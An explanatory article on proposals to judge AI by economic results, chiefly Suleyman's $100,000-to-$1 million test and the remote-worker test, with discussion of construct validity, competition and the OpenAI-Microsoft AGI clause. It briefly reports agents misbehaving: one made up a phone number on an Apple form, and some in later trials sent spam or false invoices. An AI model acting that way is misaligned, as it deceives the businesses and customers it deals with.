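# Testing AI by whether it can make money or hold a remote job

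## What are these two tests, and why were they proposed?

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) consist of questions with known answers. Two proposals would instead judge an AI by what it achieves in the economy. In the first, someone gives the AI money, usually $100,000, to see whether it can turn that into $1 million with little human help. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed this in 2023 as a "modern Turing test", according to the press reports quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. In the second, an employer takes on the AI like any new remote employee, working entirely through a computer, to see whether it can do the whole job. An AI that could do this would be a "drop-in remote worker", meaning that the employer would not have to redesign the work around it.

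Suleyman's label refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, he did this because nobody could define thinking. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now converse so fluently that the game has become much less interesting. The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* proposes asking instead whether an AI can hold down a job.

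### An exam question and a week in a shop

An exam question is written out in full, and the candidate can answer it using only the page and their memory. The examiner already has the correct answer. The question takes a few minutes, and a mistake loses the candidate a mark.

The owner of a small shop has to deal with problems that nobody has written down. On Monday the owner guesses what customers will want and orders stock. The guess is wrong, and the order ties up money needed for Thursday's bill. On Wednesday only half the stock arrives, and it is late. By Friday a customer is demanding a refund that the owner promised in an email and then forgot. There is no answer key at the end of the week, so the owner has to judge the results by the bank balance, and a good balance might be due to luck.

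Both proposals respond to the complaint that a model can do very well on exams and badly at practical work. In people, the two go together well enough for employers to hire on exam results. But as the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in a chapter for the OECD, examiners designed their tests to tell human beings apart. An accountancy exam doesn't have to check whether a candidate will remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday, because practically every candidate will, whereas a language model might not.

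A language model on its own cannot run a shop, because it only produces text. To act, it has to become an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as sending an email or running a program, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory, instructions and procedures, is called the scaffold. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. Two products sold as agents may therefore have little in common, and any test result reflects the model and its scaffold together.

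Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, tested an agent on real work and recorded everything it did. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put up a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple then took ten days to decide. The attempt cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. The agent lost track of where to find the account credentials and had to ask, and it made up a phone number when a form required one. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch does nothing.

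A coding test would have missed almost all of that. It would also have missed how close the agent came to doing the whole job, from the first instruction to the accepted result, without handing any step to a person. Humans stepped in five times, but four of those were because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and only the lost credentials counted against the agent. In the wider set of long trials that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, agents with good scaffolds stayed on task well in coding work, some of which ran for weeks, but still failed easily when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. By the spring of 2026, models no longer failed at long work in general, only at some kinds, and these were not always the kinds that a person would find hard.

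That unevenness is why generality matters. Generality is the ability to handle many different and unforeseen kinds of task, and AI has a long history of systems without it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson, IBM's later quiz-show winner, stumbled on a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. Running a business or holding a job seems like a decent way to expose this weakness, because neither stays within one skill for long. A shopkeeper, for example, has to buy stock and handle complaints on the same day.

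### The appeal of economic results

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models, can overstate a model's ability because their questions leak into the text on which companies train the models, sometimes word for word and sometimes as close paraphrases. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even when the questions stay secret, any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, so a model can get better at the test without getting better at the skill it is meant to measure. Benchmarks can also understate ability. A capable agent may score badly because it ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A live market is much harder to rehearse for because a model can't memorise next month's customers, although an agent with an internet connection can look up how other people did something similar.

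Economic tests also don't need a researcher to write an answer key, because customers decide whether to buy and employers decide whether to keep paying. This was part of the thinking behind *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark built from complete projects from real online freelance markets. According to the paper, AI systems were increasingly getting near-perfect scores on knowledge tests, and existing tests for agents used simplified settings that covered only a small part of remote work. The useless sound switch illustrates a weakness of relying on outside judges, since Apple's reviewers were deciding whether to allow an app, which is a lower bar than whether it is any good.

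The results also matter in themselves. A model's score on a biology exam is interesting mainly for what it suggests about something else, whereas an AI that reliably makes money or does a salaried job has already changed something in the world, however intelligent it is. Kenny Easwaran made this point in the comments under the Language Log post, whose author doubted that success at developing a product was a good general measure of intelligence. Easwaran replied that it did not have to be, since the $100,000 test is about whether a system will make a big difference by itself, and anything that can reliably multiply money by ten will soon have a great deal of wealth and power. Evidence about whether the test measures intelligence may therefore reveal little about whether it picks out systems that will make a big difference, and vice versa.

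### Earlier definitions by work

The best-known precedent for these tests is the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's charter. *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (The Next Web, 2018) reported the charter as new in April 2018. In it, OpenAI committed itself to making sure that AGI benefits everyone. AGI usually means a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability, but OpenAI defined it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

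This definition is demanding. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs constant supervision, "outperform" requires more than adequate work, and "most" extends that requirement across the greater part of the economy. Running one profitable business or doing one job well would fall far short. The definition also leaves much unspecified, such as which humans the system must outperform and how anyone would check. Aguilera Briones argues that most definitions of AGI hide parameters like these, and that a criterion deserves extra scrutiny when its author stands to profit from the verdict. When Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AGI has already arrived against five families of definition, the economic family gave no answer either way, because nobody had supplied evidence that AI was substituting for labour. A trial in a real job would produce some such evidence. OpenAI itself has become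 less specific in places. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in terms of AGI without repeating the charter's definition.

The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal at length. His sample included physical jobs, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, as well as desk jobs, such as paralegal and programmer. The remote-worker test keeps only the jobs that a person can do through a computer, so the AI doesn't need a body.

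### What the tests are supposed to settle

The two tests reflect a dispute about how far current methods can go. Skeptics say these methods produce broad knowledge but not dependable, adaptive agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal over weeks, notice that things have changed and learn on the job. Others think developers are quickly adding what is missing.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said he expected a "decade of agents", while the industry was advertising a year of them. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away from matching industry hype* lists his reasons, including that the models have no reliable memory and lack basic cognitive abilities. He found coding agents useful, but in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) highlighted, he described an agent as something like an employee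 or intern one would hire, and he thought existing agents were nowhere near that standard.

Patel's own argument is the sharper of the two, I think it is fair to say of any reading that cares about generality.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI labs were training skills into their models one at a time, and that a supply chain of companies had emerged to build practice environments where a model learns to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A new hire doesn't need this kind of training. Patel reasoned that the approach would be doomed if a machine that learns as people do were close, so he could not see why people who expected such a machine soon were also enthusiastic about the approach.

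Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed with much of this. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argued that outside coding, missing context and trouble with specific tasks, especially the details of using a computer, were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence. He thought much of that was "eminently solvable quickly" if somebody put in the work. By late 2026 his expectations had changed considerably. In *AI #195*, he wrote that if trends continued and nobody slowed down, AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year, though they also might not. The skeptical statements predate the models he was writing about, which weakens them somewhat because the field moves so fast, but such an uncertain forecast does not refute them.

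Exam scores have done little to bring the sides together, because each can interpret them to fit its own view. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI able to automate complex knowledge work would arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that models could not reason through unfamiliar problems, and cited a set of abstract puzzles called ARC on which the best model scored 43 percent and the average human 84. Within two years, researchers had released harder successors to ARC and other benchmarks. Believers can say this overturned Kannegieter's prediction, while skeptics can answer that developers trained for the puzzles.

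This is why there is interest in signposts, observable events that people agree beforehand would count for or against a view. The agreement has to come first. Aguilera Briones notes that when a research team claimed in 2023 to have found "sparks" of general intelligence in a model, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. Both sides could at least name in advance an event such as a model lasting a year in an ordinary remote job, or running a business that grows tenfold without rescue. They would also have to agree on the conditions, because if a developer had spent months training a model on that very job, a skeptic like Patel could accept every result and still say that it showed only one more skill trained into the model.

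## What does the $100,000 test ask an AI to do?

The conditions of the $100,000 test would have to come from Suleyman's own wording, which has changed over the years. The idea became public on 20 June 2023, when Bloomberg reported it from his forthcoming book. In the passage Language Log quotes, the AI has to research an opportunity in online retail, generate blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, and sell the product on Amazon or Walmart.com.

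Suleyman set out the test in July 2023 in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The AI would start with $100,000 and have to act on a single instruction, "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The book followed in September, and a LessWrong *Book review* quotes nearly the same instruction from it, with Amazon as the platform.

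In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the post, and Agarwal (2026) covered it on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The word "legally" is new and rules out fraud, though a seller can break a platform's rules without breaking the law. The new wording omits the retail platform and the time limit of a few months.

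### From the product idea to the refund

Suleyman described the work most fully in a radio interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023). The AI might decide to invent a product and go online to find out what people like and dislike. It would contact a manufacturer, perhaps in China, negotiate the price and the design, then sell the product on Amazon or elsewhere and produce the marketing. In his essay, the work also includes contracts and dealings with logistics hubs.

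These steps depend on one another. The agent can't set a price until it knows what the factory, platform, delivery company and advertising will cost. If it starts advertising before the stock arrives, it pays to attract customers it can't serve, so it has to remember the delivery date the factory gave it weeks earlier. In 2023, Suleyman named hierarchical planning and reliable memory as the main technical obstacles. Hierarchical planning means breaking one large goal into smaller ones and fitting them back together.

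Suleyman didn't mention returns, but a shop that sells tens of thousands of items will get some back, and the agent has to decide whether to refund the customer, send a replacement or complain to the factory. He didn't mention reinvestment either, although the agent would almost have to reinvest to reach the target in time. Suppose it takes two months to have goods made, shipped and sold, so that four months allow two rounds. An agent that puts all its money into each round must multiply it by about 3.2 each time. At a gain of 50 percent per round, which most shopkeepers would consider very good, the agent would need six rounds, or a year. Dropshipping, where the supplier sends each order straight to the customer, eases the problem because the agent doesn't have to buy stock in advance. Suleyman's example in the Marketplace interview uses dropshipping.

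Suleyman's test allows the AI some human help. In the essay, people still approve "various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts, for legal and banking reasons covered in a later section. When Rob Wiblin asked about this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023, Suleyman called the allowance for minor human oversight a "cheeky addition" but a very significant one. In that interview, he said a person would register the company and manage the bank account. Managing an account could involve more than the formality of opening one, such as deciding which bills to pay.

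The approvals are a bigger loophole. If a person rejects three bad product ideas and accepts the fourth, that is an intervention (a human act that changes what the AI does), and the person deserves some of the credit for the profit.

In March 2023, three months before Bloomberg's report, the writer Jackson Fall told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to act as an "entrepreneurial AI" called HustleGPT with a budget of $100. Fall had to carry out the plan that GPT-4 chose. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, the model began by telling him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products. The site's blog posts would link to shops such as Amazon and earn a commission on the resulting sales.

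ACS gives no final result. Even a large profit would have been hard to interpret, because Fall could correct or improve the advice each time he acted on it. ACS places HustleGPT at the level of outlining a strategy and drafting some copy. Suleyman thought current models were already good at those tasks, and he meant his test to go beyond them.

### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman calls an AI that could pass the test artificial capable intelligence, or ACI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar place ACI between today's AI and AGI. An ACI can achieve "a wide range of complex tasks" but is still far from fully general. They define AGI as the point at which an AI performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, so by their definitions a system could pass the $100,000 test and still be far from AGI.

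Bloomberg described ACI as programs that can "set goals" and achieve complex tasks with little human help. In the test, though, a person sets the goal and the AI only has to work out the steps. Suleyman treats the two abilities differently, and told Wiblin that people should hesitate before designing models to form their own goals independently of human oversight.

In the essay, he explains that he wanted a new category because he thought public debate had focused on the AI already on people's phones and a speculative superintelligence, and had neglected systems that would soon have a large practical effect. The Turing test couldn't identify those systems. He told Marketplace that fluent conversation had not clearly brought anyone closer to knowing whether AIs were intelligent. He also complained to Bloomberg, in remarks quoted in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence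 is outdated*, that the old test doesn't show whether a system can plan over long periods.

So he set the question of intelligence aside and asked what a system can do. He told Marketplace that the dollar was only a unit of measurement and that making money wasn't the point. He argued that the result would matter because a vast range of business tasks need only a computer, so he thought an AI that could run this business could also do much of what other companies do, including hiring and lobbying. That is a lot to infer from one online shop, and the Language Log post suggested that people in other fields would rather define ACI by their own work, such as managing a lawsuit or a home renovation.

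Suleyman also seems to have changed his attitude to an AI passing the test. In 2023 he wanted a conversation and probably a pause before anyone put such a system into use. In the January 2026 post, he described a pass as "the next big milestone" he was watching for on the way to AGI.

Suleyman's meaning of "AGI" had also moved closer to his meaning of "ACI". *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of his Financial Times interview that February, uses "professional-grade AGI" to mean a system that can do most of a regular professional's daily tasks, which is a much lower bar than beating the smartest humans at everything.

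### The forecasts, and one claimed pass

Bloomberg reported in June 2023 that Suleyman expected a pass within two years. His own essay more cautiously put it at "as little as two years away", and he told Wiblin he had meant that it was plausible with minor human oversight. He was bolder in the book passage in the *Book review*, where he expected AI to pass within a year with slight human help and thought it would probably need no help in three to five years.

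The one-year forecast ran out in September 2024 and the two-year forecast in the summer of 2025, with no documented pass by either date. In December 2025, Suleyman still considered the test unpassed and expected agents to pass it within about two years, according to notes on a podcast interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). Two months later, according to Stellar Moments, he expected models to pass during 2026. Both predictions come from other people's summaries, which may have dropped some of his hedging.

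As of early October 2026, the most recent forecast has less than three months left, and the period in which the book predicted a fully autonomous pass has only just begun. Small trials so far offer little support for the forecast. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447*, an agent brought in no new revenue in 24 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one of the ventures had made four sales and lost $177. Neither was a complete attempt with $100,000 over several months, so they count against the forecast but don't settle it.

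In the same Financial Times interview, Suleyman predicted more broadly that AI would fully automate most tasks in computer-based white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* points out that he didn't make clear whether AI would only be able to do these tasks by then or would already be doing them across the economy.

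The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claims in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* that an AI called Truth Terminal has already passed the test. The researcher Andy Ayrey released this agent on X in mid-2024 to debate and joke with people. The investor Marc Andreessen liked it enough to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Truth Terminal then promoted GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on jokes and attention). The coin's total value rose above $800 million, and the value of the agent's wallet rose above $1 million.

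Truth Terminal doesn't pass under the 2023 wording, because it didn't design a product, deal with a manufacturer or sell anything on a retail platform. The case is closer under the 2026 wording, since growing $50,000 into $1 million is a larger multiple than Suleyman asked for. But Diamandis doesn't explain how the $50,000 became the million. If admirers sent the agent coins, or if the coins it already held rose in price, then it never used the $50,000 to make more money. He also gives the wallet's market value, and if much of that was in GOAT, selling it might have pushed the price down. Nor does he describe what Ayrey did. Truth Terminal does show that an AI can attract attention worth a great deal of money, which is impressive but different from running a business.

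### What the wording leaves open

Reports differ on what the AI had to produce. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes a profit of $1 million, while Bloomberg and Fortune describe turning $100,000 into $1 million. Read strictly, a $1 million profit would leave the AI with $1.1 million, while turning $100,000 into $1 million requires a gain of only $900,000. "Make $1 million" could also refer to sales, since people often describe a shop's size that way.

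Verdict took the test to mean growing the money through investments. Hackaday objected that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could do this, given enough time. The objection fails against the 2023 wording, which requires the AI to sell on a retail platform and gives it only a few months. The 2026 post contains neither restriction. At a steady return of 7 percent a year, $100,000 grows to $1 million in about 34 years, which is legal and requires almost no intelligence. Suleyman presumably still had a business in mind, since a month later he again described an AI that invents and markets a product, but a developer could cite the post and enter a trading program.

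Even the time limit of "a few months" is vague, and six months would make the test much easier than three because the AI could reinvest its profits for longer. Suleyman doesn't say whether the AI may start with an existing audience, such as a developer's ten million followers or a seller account with years of good reviews, either of which might be worth more than the $100,000. He also doesn't say who pays for the computing, which can be a serious cost, as it was for the agent that built the iPhone app.

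To see how much these choices matter, suppose an agent starts with $100,000 and spends four months selling a kitchen gadget, using the money from early sales to order more stock.

| Over four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales (44,000 gadgets at $25) | $1,100,000 |
| Refunds (2,400 gadgets) | −$60,000 |
| Payments to the factory (50,000 gadgets at $6) | −$300,000 |
| Platform fees and shipping | −$330,000 |
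| Advertising | −$250,000 |
| Cash added | $160,000 |
| Cash at the end, with the original $100,000 | $260,000 |

The agent also has 6,000 unsold gadgets, which cost $36,000 to make, so its profit is $196,000. The developer has separately paid $30,000 for computing.

The agent passes if the test measures sales, even after refunds, but fails by a wide margin if it measures profit or money in the bank, although the profit would be very good for a human shopkeeper. If the test measures what the company is worth, the result depends on whether the $30,000 computing bill is charged to the business. Without that charge, the business would earn $588,000 a year at this pace, and a buyer willing to pay two years' profit would value it at $1,176,000, so the agent passes. With the charge, the yearly profit falls to $498,000 and the price to $996,000, so the agent fails by $4,000.

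## Does making a profit show general intelligence?

If an agent turned $100,000 into $1 million and everyone agreed on the accounting, its developer would probably claim that the agent was generally intelligent, not just good at selling a product such as kitchen gadgets. Whether the profit supports that claim depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what people use it to measure.

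The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955. It is most useful for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For a simpler example, suppose a teacher tests arithmetic with word problems in English. A girl who arrived from Brazil last month gets a low mark because she can't read the questions, and a boy who has seen last year's paper gets a high one. The teacher has added up both marks correctly, but neither is good evidence of how well the child does arithmetic. Profit can likewise make an AI's general intelligence look lower or higher than it is.

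AI researchers often give no evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53 percent of the benchmark papers offered any such evidence. One example of the problem is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

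Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure only the phenomenon they care about. Profit does badly by that standard because it also depends on shipping costs, the season and rivals' prices. It does better on realism because running a shop is a complete real-world task, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review used such tasks.

### The case for profit

Most long tests for agents still have a correct answer, and conditions don't change while the agent works. *Business Arena* (2026), which describes a simulated marketplace for testing agents, contrasts this with a real market, where conditions change, important facts are hidden and each decision affects the others. No single sequence of moves is correct. Competitors also respond, so if an agent finds a product that sells well, others will copy it and the agent has to think of something else.

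A business also continues after each success. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that an ordinary agent task ends once the agent reaches the goal, however long that takes, and is graded only on what the agent delivered. Such a task can't show whether the agent would use one month's experience to do better the next.

A business also needs all of these skills at once. Suppose it depends on eight kinds of work, any of which can ruin it, and an agent has a 95 percent chance of handling each one acceptably. The business survives about 66 percent of the time. If the agent's chance with just one kind of work, such as dealing with the factory, drops to 30 percent, the business survives only about 21 percent of the time. On an exam that averaged the eight skills, the same weakness would lower the expected score only from 95 to about 87 percent.

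This is a good argument, but real businesses can survive more weaknesses than the sum implies. An owner who takes terrible photographs can pay a photographer, and a product that people badly want can sell despite a clumsy advertisement. One great strength can therefore make up for several weaknesses, which is roughly how a narrow system might pass the test.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used the benchmark scores of leading models to test whether economic benchmarks measure a separate ability that other benchmarks miss. If they do, their scores should rise and fall together in a way that the other scores don't explain. By a rule Zhu had set in advance, they did not. Zhu then left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. With the statistical methods that fitted best, several underlying abilities predicted the economic scores better than one general ability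 did, but they also predicted the other benchmarks better. With another family of methods, one general ability predicted better.

So models seem to differ in more than one way, but no ability is specific to economic benchmarks. That counts somewhat against the hope that economic tests measure something exams can't. Still, Zhu analysed benchmark scores, and keeping a business running for months may require abilities that no benchmark in the set required.

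### Profit without generality

A Language Log blogger was puzzled when he first saw a headline about Suleyman's test because, he wrote, people don't usually think of machine trading as a measure of intelligence, or at least not of the system's intelligence rather than its designer's. A program that exploits tiny price differences between two exchanges might earn millions but be unable to answer a customer's email.

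Dishonest methods can also make money without requiring much intelligence. A commenter on the same post mentioned news from that day that AI-generated drivel had reached some of Amazon's e-book bestseller lists. A seller can do that with a crude text generator and many uploads. Some of the agents in later trials sent spam or false invoices.

Suleyman's wording doesn't rule out an existing audience, which may also buy up the stock whatever the agent writes in the listing. Subsidies are harder to spot. Suppose an agent buys goods for $20 and sells them for $22, while its developer quietly pays $5 per order for computing and customer support. The agent's accounts show a $2 profit on each sale, but the whole operation loses $3.

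Even an honest, unsubsidised profit depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its ability. Aguilera Briones reports the standard criticism of economic definitions of AGI, that economic value is not a cognitive property, so a definition by market effect combines a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. In the gadget example from the previous section, if the platform cut its commission by five percentage points, the agent's profit would rise by about $55,000 without any change in its intelligence.

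Gizmodo (2023) objected that an AI might sell a product that is neither good nor helpful to people. This is a fair objection to using profit to measure social value, but it matters less for generality, since a person can show great versatility in selling something useless.

### Generality without profit

The Language Log author also noted that many intelligent, capable people would choose not to play this game, or would be bad at it. A commenter thought Einstein would have failed, though he added that it was trite to say people are useless outside their own field. He had a point, because nobody should expect a general mind to excel at everything, yet the $100,000 test requires it to excel at one particular thing, and quickly.

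Suleyman gives no human base rate for his test, meaning the share of competent adults who would pass on the same terms. Business statistics give only a loose idea of it. In the United States, roughly a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five, according to long-running figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of those owners retired or found something better to do, but staying open is also much easier than growing tenfold in a few months. Fewer than one in a hundred capable adults may well pass, although that is a guess.

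Take one in a hundred anyway. An AI that fails has then done what 99 out of 100 capable people would have done, so the failure is almost no evidence against its generality. The value of a pass depends on how often narrow systems pass. If one in a hundred of them also succeeds, through trading tricks or borrowed fame, a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind. If strict rules reduce that to one in ten thousand, a general system is a hundred times more likely to pass than a narrow one. A pass would then be strong evidence, even though nearly all general systems would still fail. (A developer who enters a thousand copies and reports the best one spoils these odds, which is a matter for the next section.)

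### Competition moves the target

A seller's margin always depends on what the other sellers can do. This makes a market something like an exam graded on a curve, which, unlike other exams, is harder to do well on when the other candidates are good.

Suppose a gadget costs $20 to make, advertise and deliver. An agent starts with $100,000, takes two months to turn cash into inventory and back, and reinvests everything. When it is the only seller, it charges $40. Then other people start running the same model, and each copy undercuts the rest to win customers.

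| Identical agents in the market | Price | Gain per two-month round | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 100% | 8 months |
| 5 | $25 | 25% | 22 months |
| 50 | $21 | 5% | 8 years |

The agent is equally capable in every row. The example's assumptions favor the agent, since customers buy everything it orders, however large the orders become, and advertising prices stay the same even when 50 agents bid for the same space. Most of the lost profit goes to customers, who pay $21 for a $40 gadget.

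A pass therefore shows that an AI is ahead of its competitors, and what else it shows depends on who they were. An agent that passed when nearly all its rivals were people with day jobs might fail a few years later against copies of itself. The test gets harder as AI improves, and could become almost impossible to pass once very capable AI is widespread. Some profit would still be possible, because an agent that is good at finding new products can keep moving to markets the others haven't reached, as human entrepreneurs do.

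Defining AGI by the work it can do has a similar problem. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call humans a "moving target". As AI makes a task cheaper, the task loses value, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. This would affect Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann's "Economic Turing Test", described in *Pathways to AGI* (2026). An agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. If AI made bookkeeping nearly free, the test would give less weight to bookkeeping and more to jobs the AI couldn't do.

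### Repairing the test

The obvious fix is for the organisers to ban trading, fraud, existing audiences and undisclosed subsidies, which would remove most of the easy ways for a narrow system to pass. But every ban also removes some of the openness that made running a business attractive as a test. An agent that may only sell physical goods on one platform, from an approved list of suppliers, is close to sitting an exam again. Bans also wouldn't solve the problem of the human base rate.

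The organisers could compare the AI with human entrepreneurs by giving them the same $100,000, the same months and the same kind of new seller account, and charging both sides for everything they use. If three of 50 people reach $1 million and the AI makes $300,000, it might still rank near the top. Competition would also be less of a problem, because the people would face the same crowded market in the same season. Only about a third of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline, even though most of those tests were far cheaper to run than this one. Fifty people would need $5 million in starting capital, and the most capable might have better opportunities elsewhere. The comparison wouldn't show how much of the AI's profit came from the product and the market, but the organisers could estimate that by having a simple fixed program run an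 identical shop.

Another fix is to score the agent's decisions as well as its profit. Kapoor and colleagues place AI evaluations on a scale from single questions, through agent tests that look only at the outcome, to long real-world trials in which researchers study what the agent did. A test scored on profit alone is long and realistic, but it still looks only at the outcome. *Business Arena* examines which opportunities were available to the agent and which decisions captured them, so an agent that chose well but faced a bad market can still get credit.

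*BizAgentBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to rule-following. Its 50 tasks come from the procedures of a large payments company and are accompanied by 789 guidance documents, some of them outdated or contradictory. Automatic checks test whether the agent reached the goal and kept to the constraints, without requiring a particular route. In a profit test, similar checks would catch an agent that made money by ignoring the refund policy.

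Process scores have a weakness too, because somebody has to decide what a good decision looks like. Profit was attractive partly because nobody had to write an answer key. Process scores are also expensive enough that people look for shortcuts. OpenAI designed GDPval, its test of professional work, for expert human graders, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model.

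Finally, the organisers could use several different businesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that many imperfect measures can together give a decent estimate of an ability if researchers combine them with a proper statistical model. A shop, a translation agency and a small software firm would be better evidence of generality than three shops, because one lucky product or narrow skill couldn't make all three succeed. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age in September 2026 that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

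### The $100 billion definition

The largest attempt to define AGI by profit was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. For years, the contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a clause needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the phrase in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

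In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition applied in addition to the requirement to outperform humans. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

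The $100 billion threshold is a worse measure of intelligence than the $100,000 test. It was based on what investors were owed, so promising them half as much would have halved the threshold for AGI. A company could also earn $100 billion by selling subscriptions to a useful but limited chatbot, with thousands of employees doing the work it couldn't. *Pathways to AGI* raises this problem when it questions how an AGI would "generate" the profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value. Because the wording referred to the ability to generate profits, OpenAI might have claimed success before earning the money. The threshold made more sense as a contract term, because it protected investors from an early declaration of AGI that would cut off their returns.

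According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. A new agreement on 28 October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, but OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue only until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members or give criteria for them to apply. Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 saying that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, so the panel seems to have replaced OpenAI as the final judge, but not necessarily under a new definition.

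The panel lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI.

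That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In a report that Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra at the launch, although GDPval is the OpenAI test closest to the charter's definition. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, since GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs, but it would have been more relevant than the puzzle and mathematics scores that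 OpenAI did publish.

### Whether the threshold matters

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in May 2025 that such a declaration would change very little. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because it affected the war at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to change the economy because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. They think AI will take decades too, whatever a model can do when it is released.

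This leads them to a sharper objection to economic definitions. They argue that outperforming humans at most valuable work is a property of the world, not of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a "category error". They give the example of a medical researcher's job, which an AI can't do, however capable it is, because society won't let it run large experiments on people.

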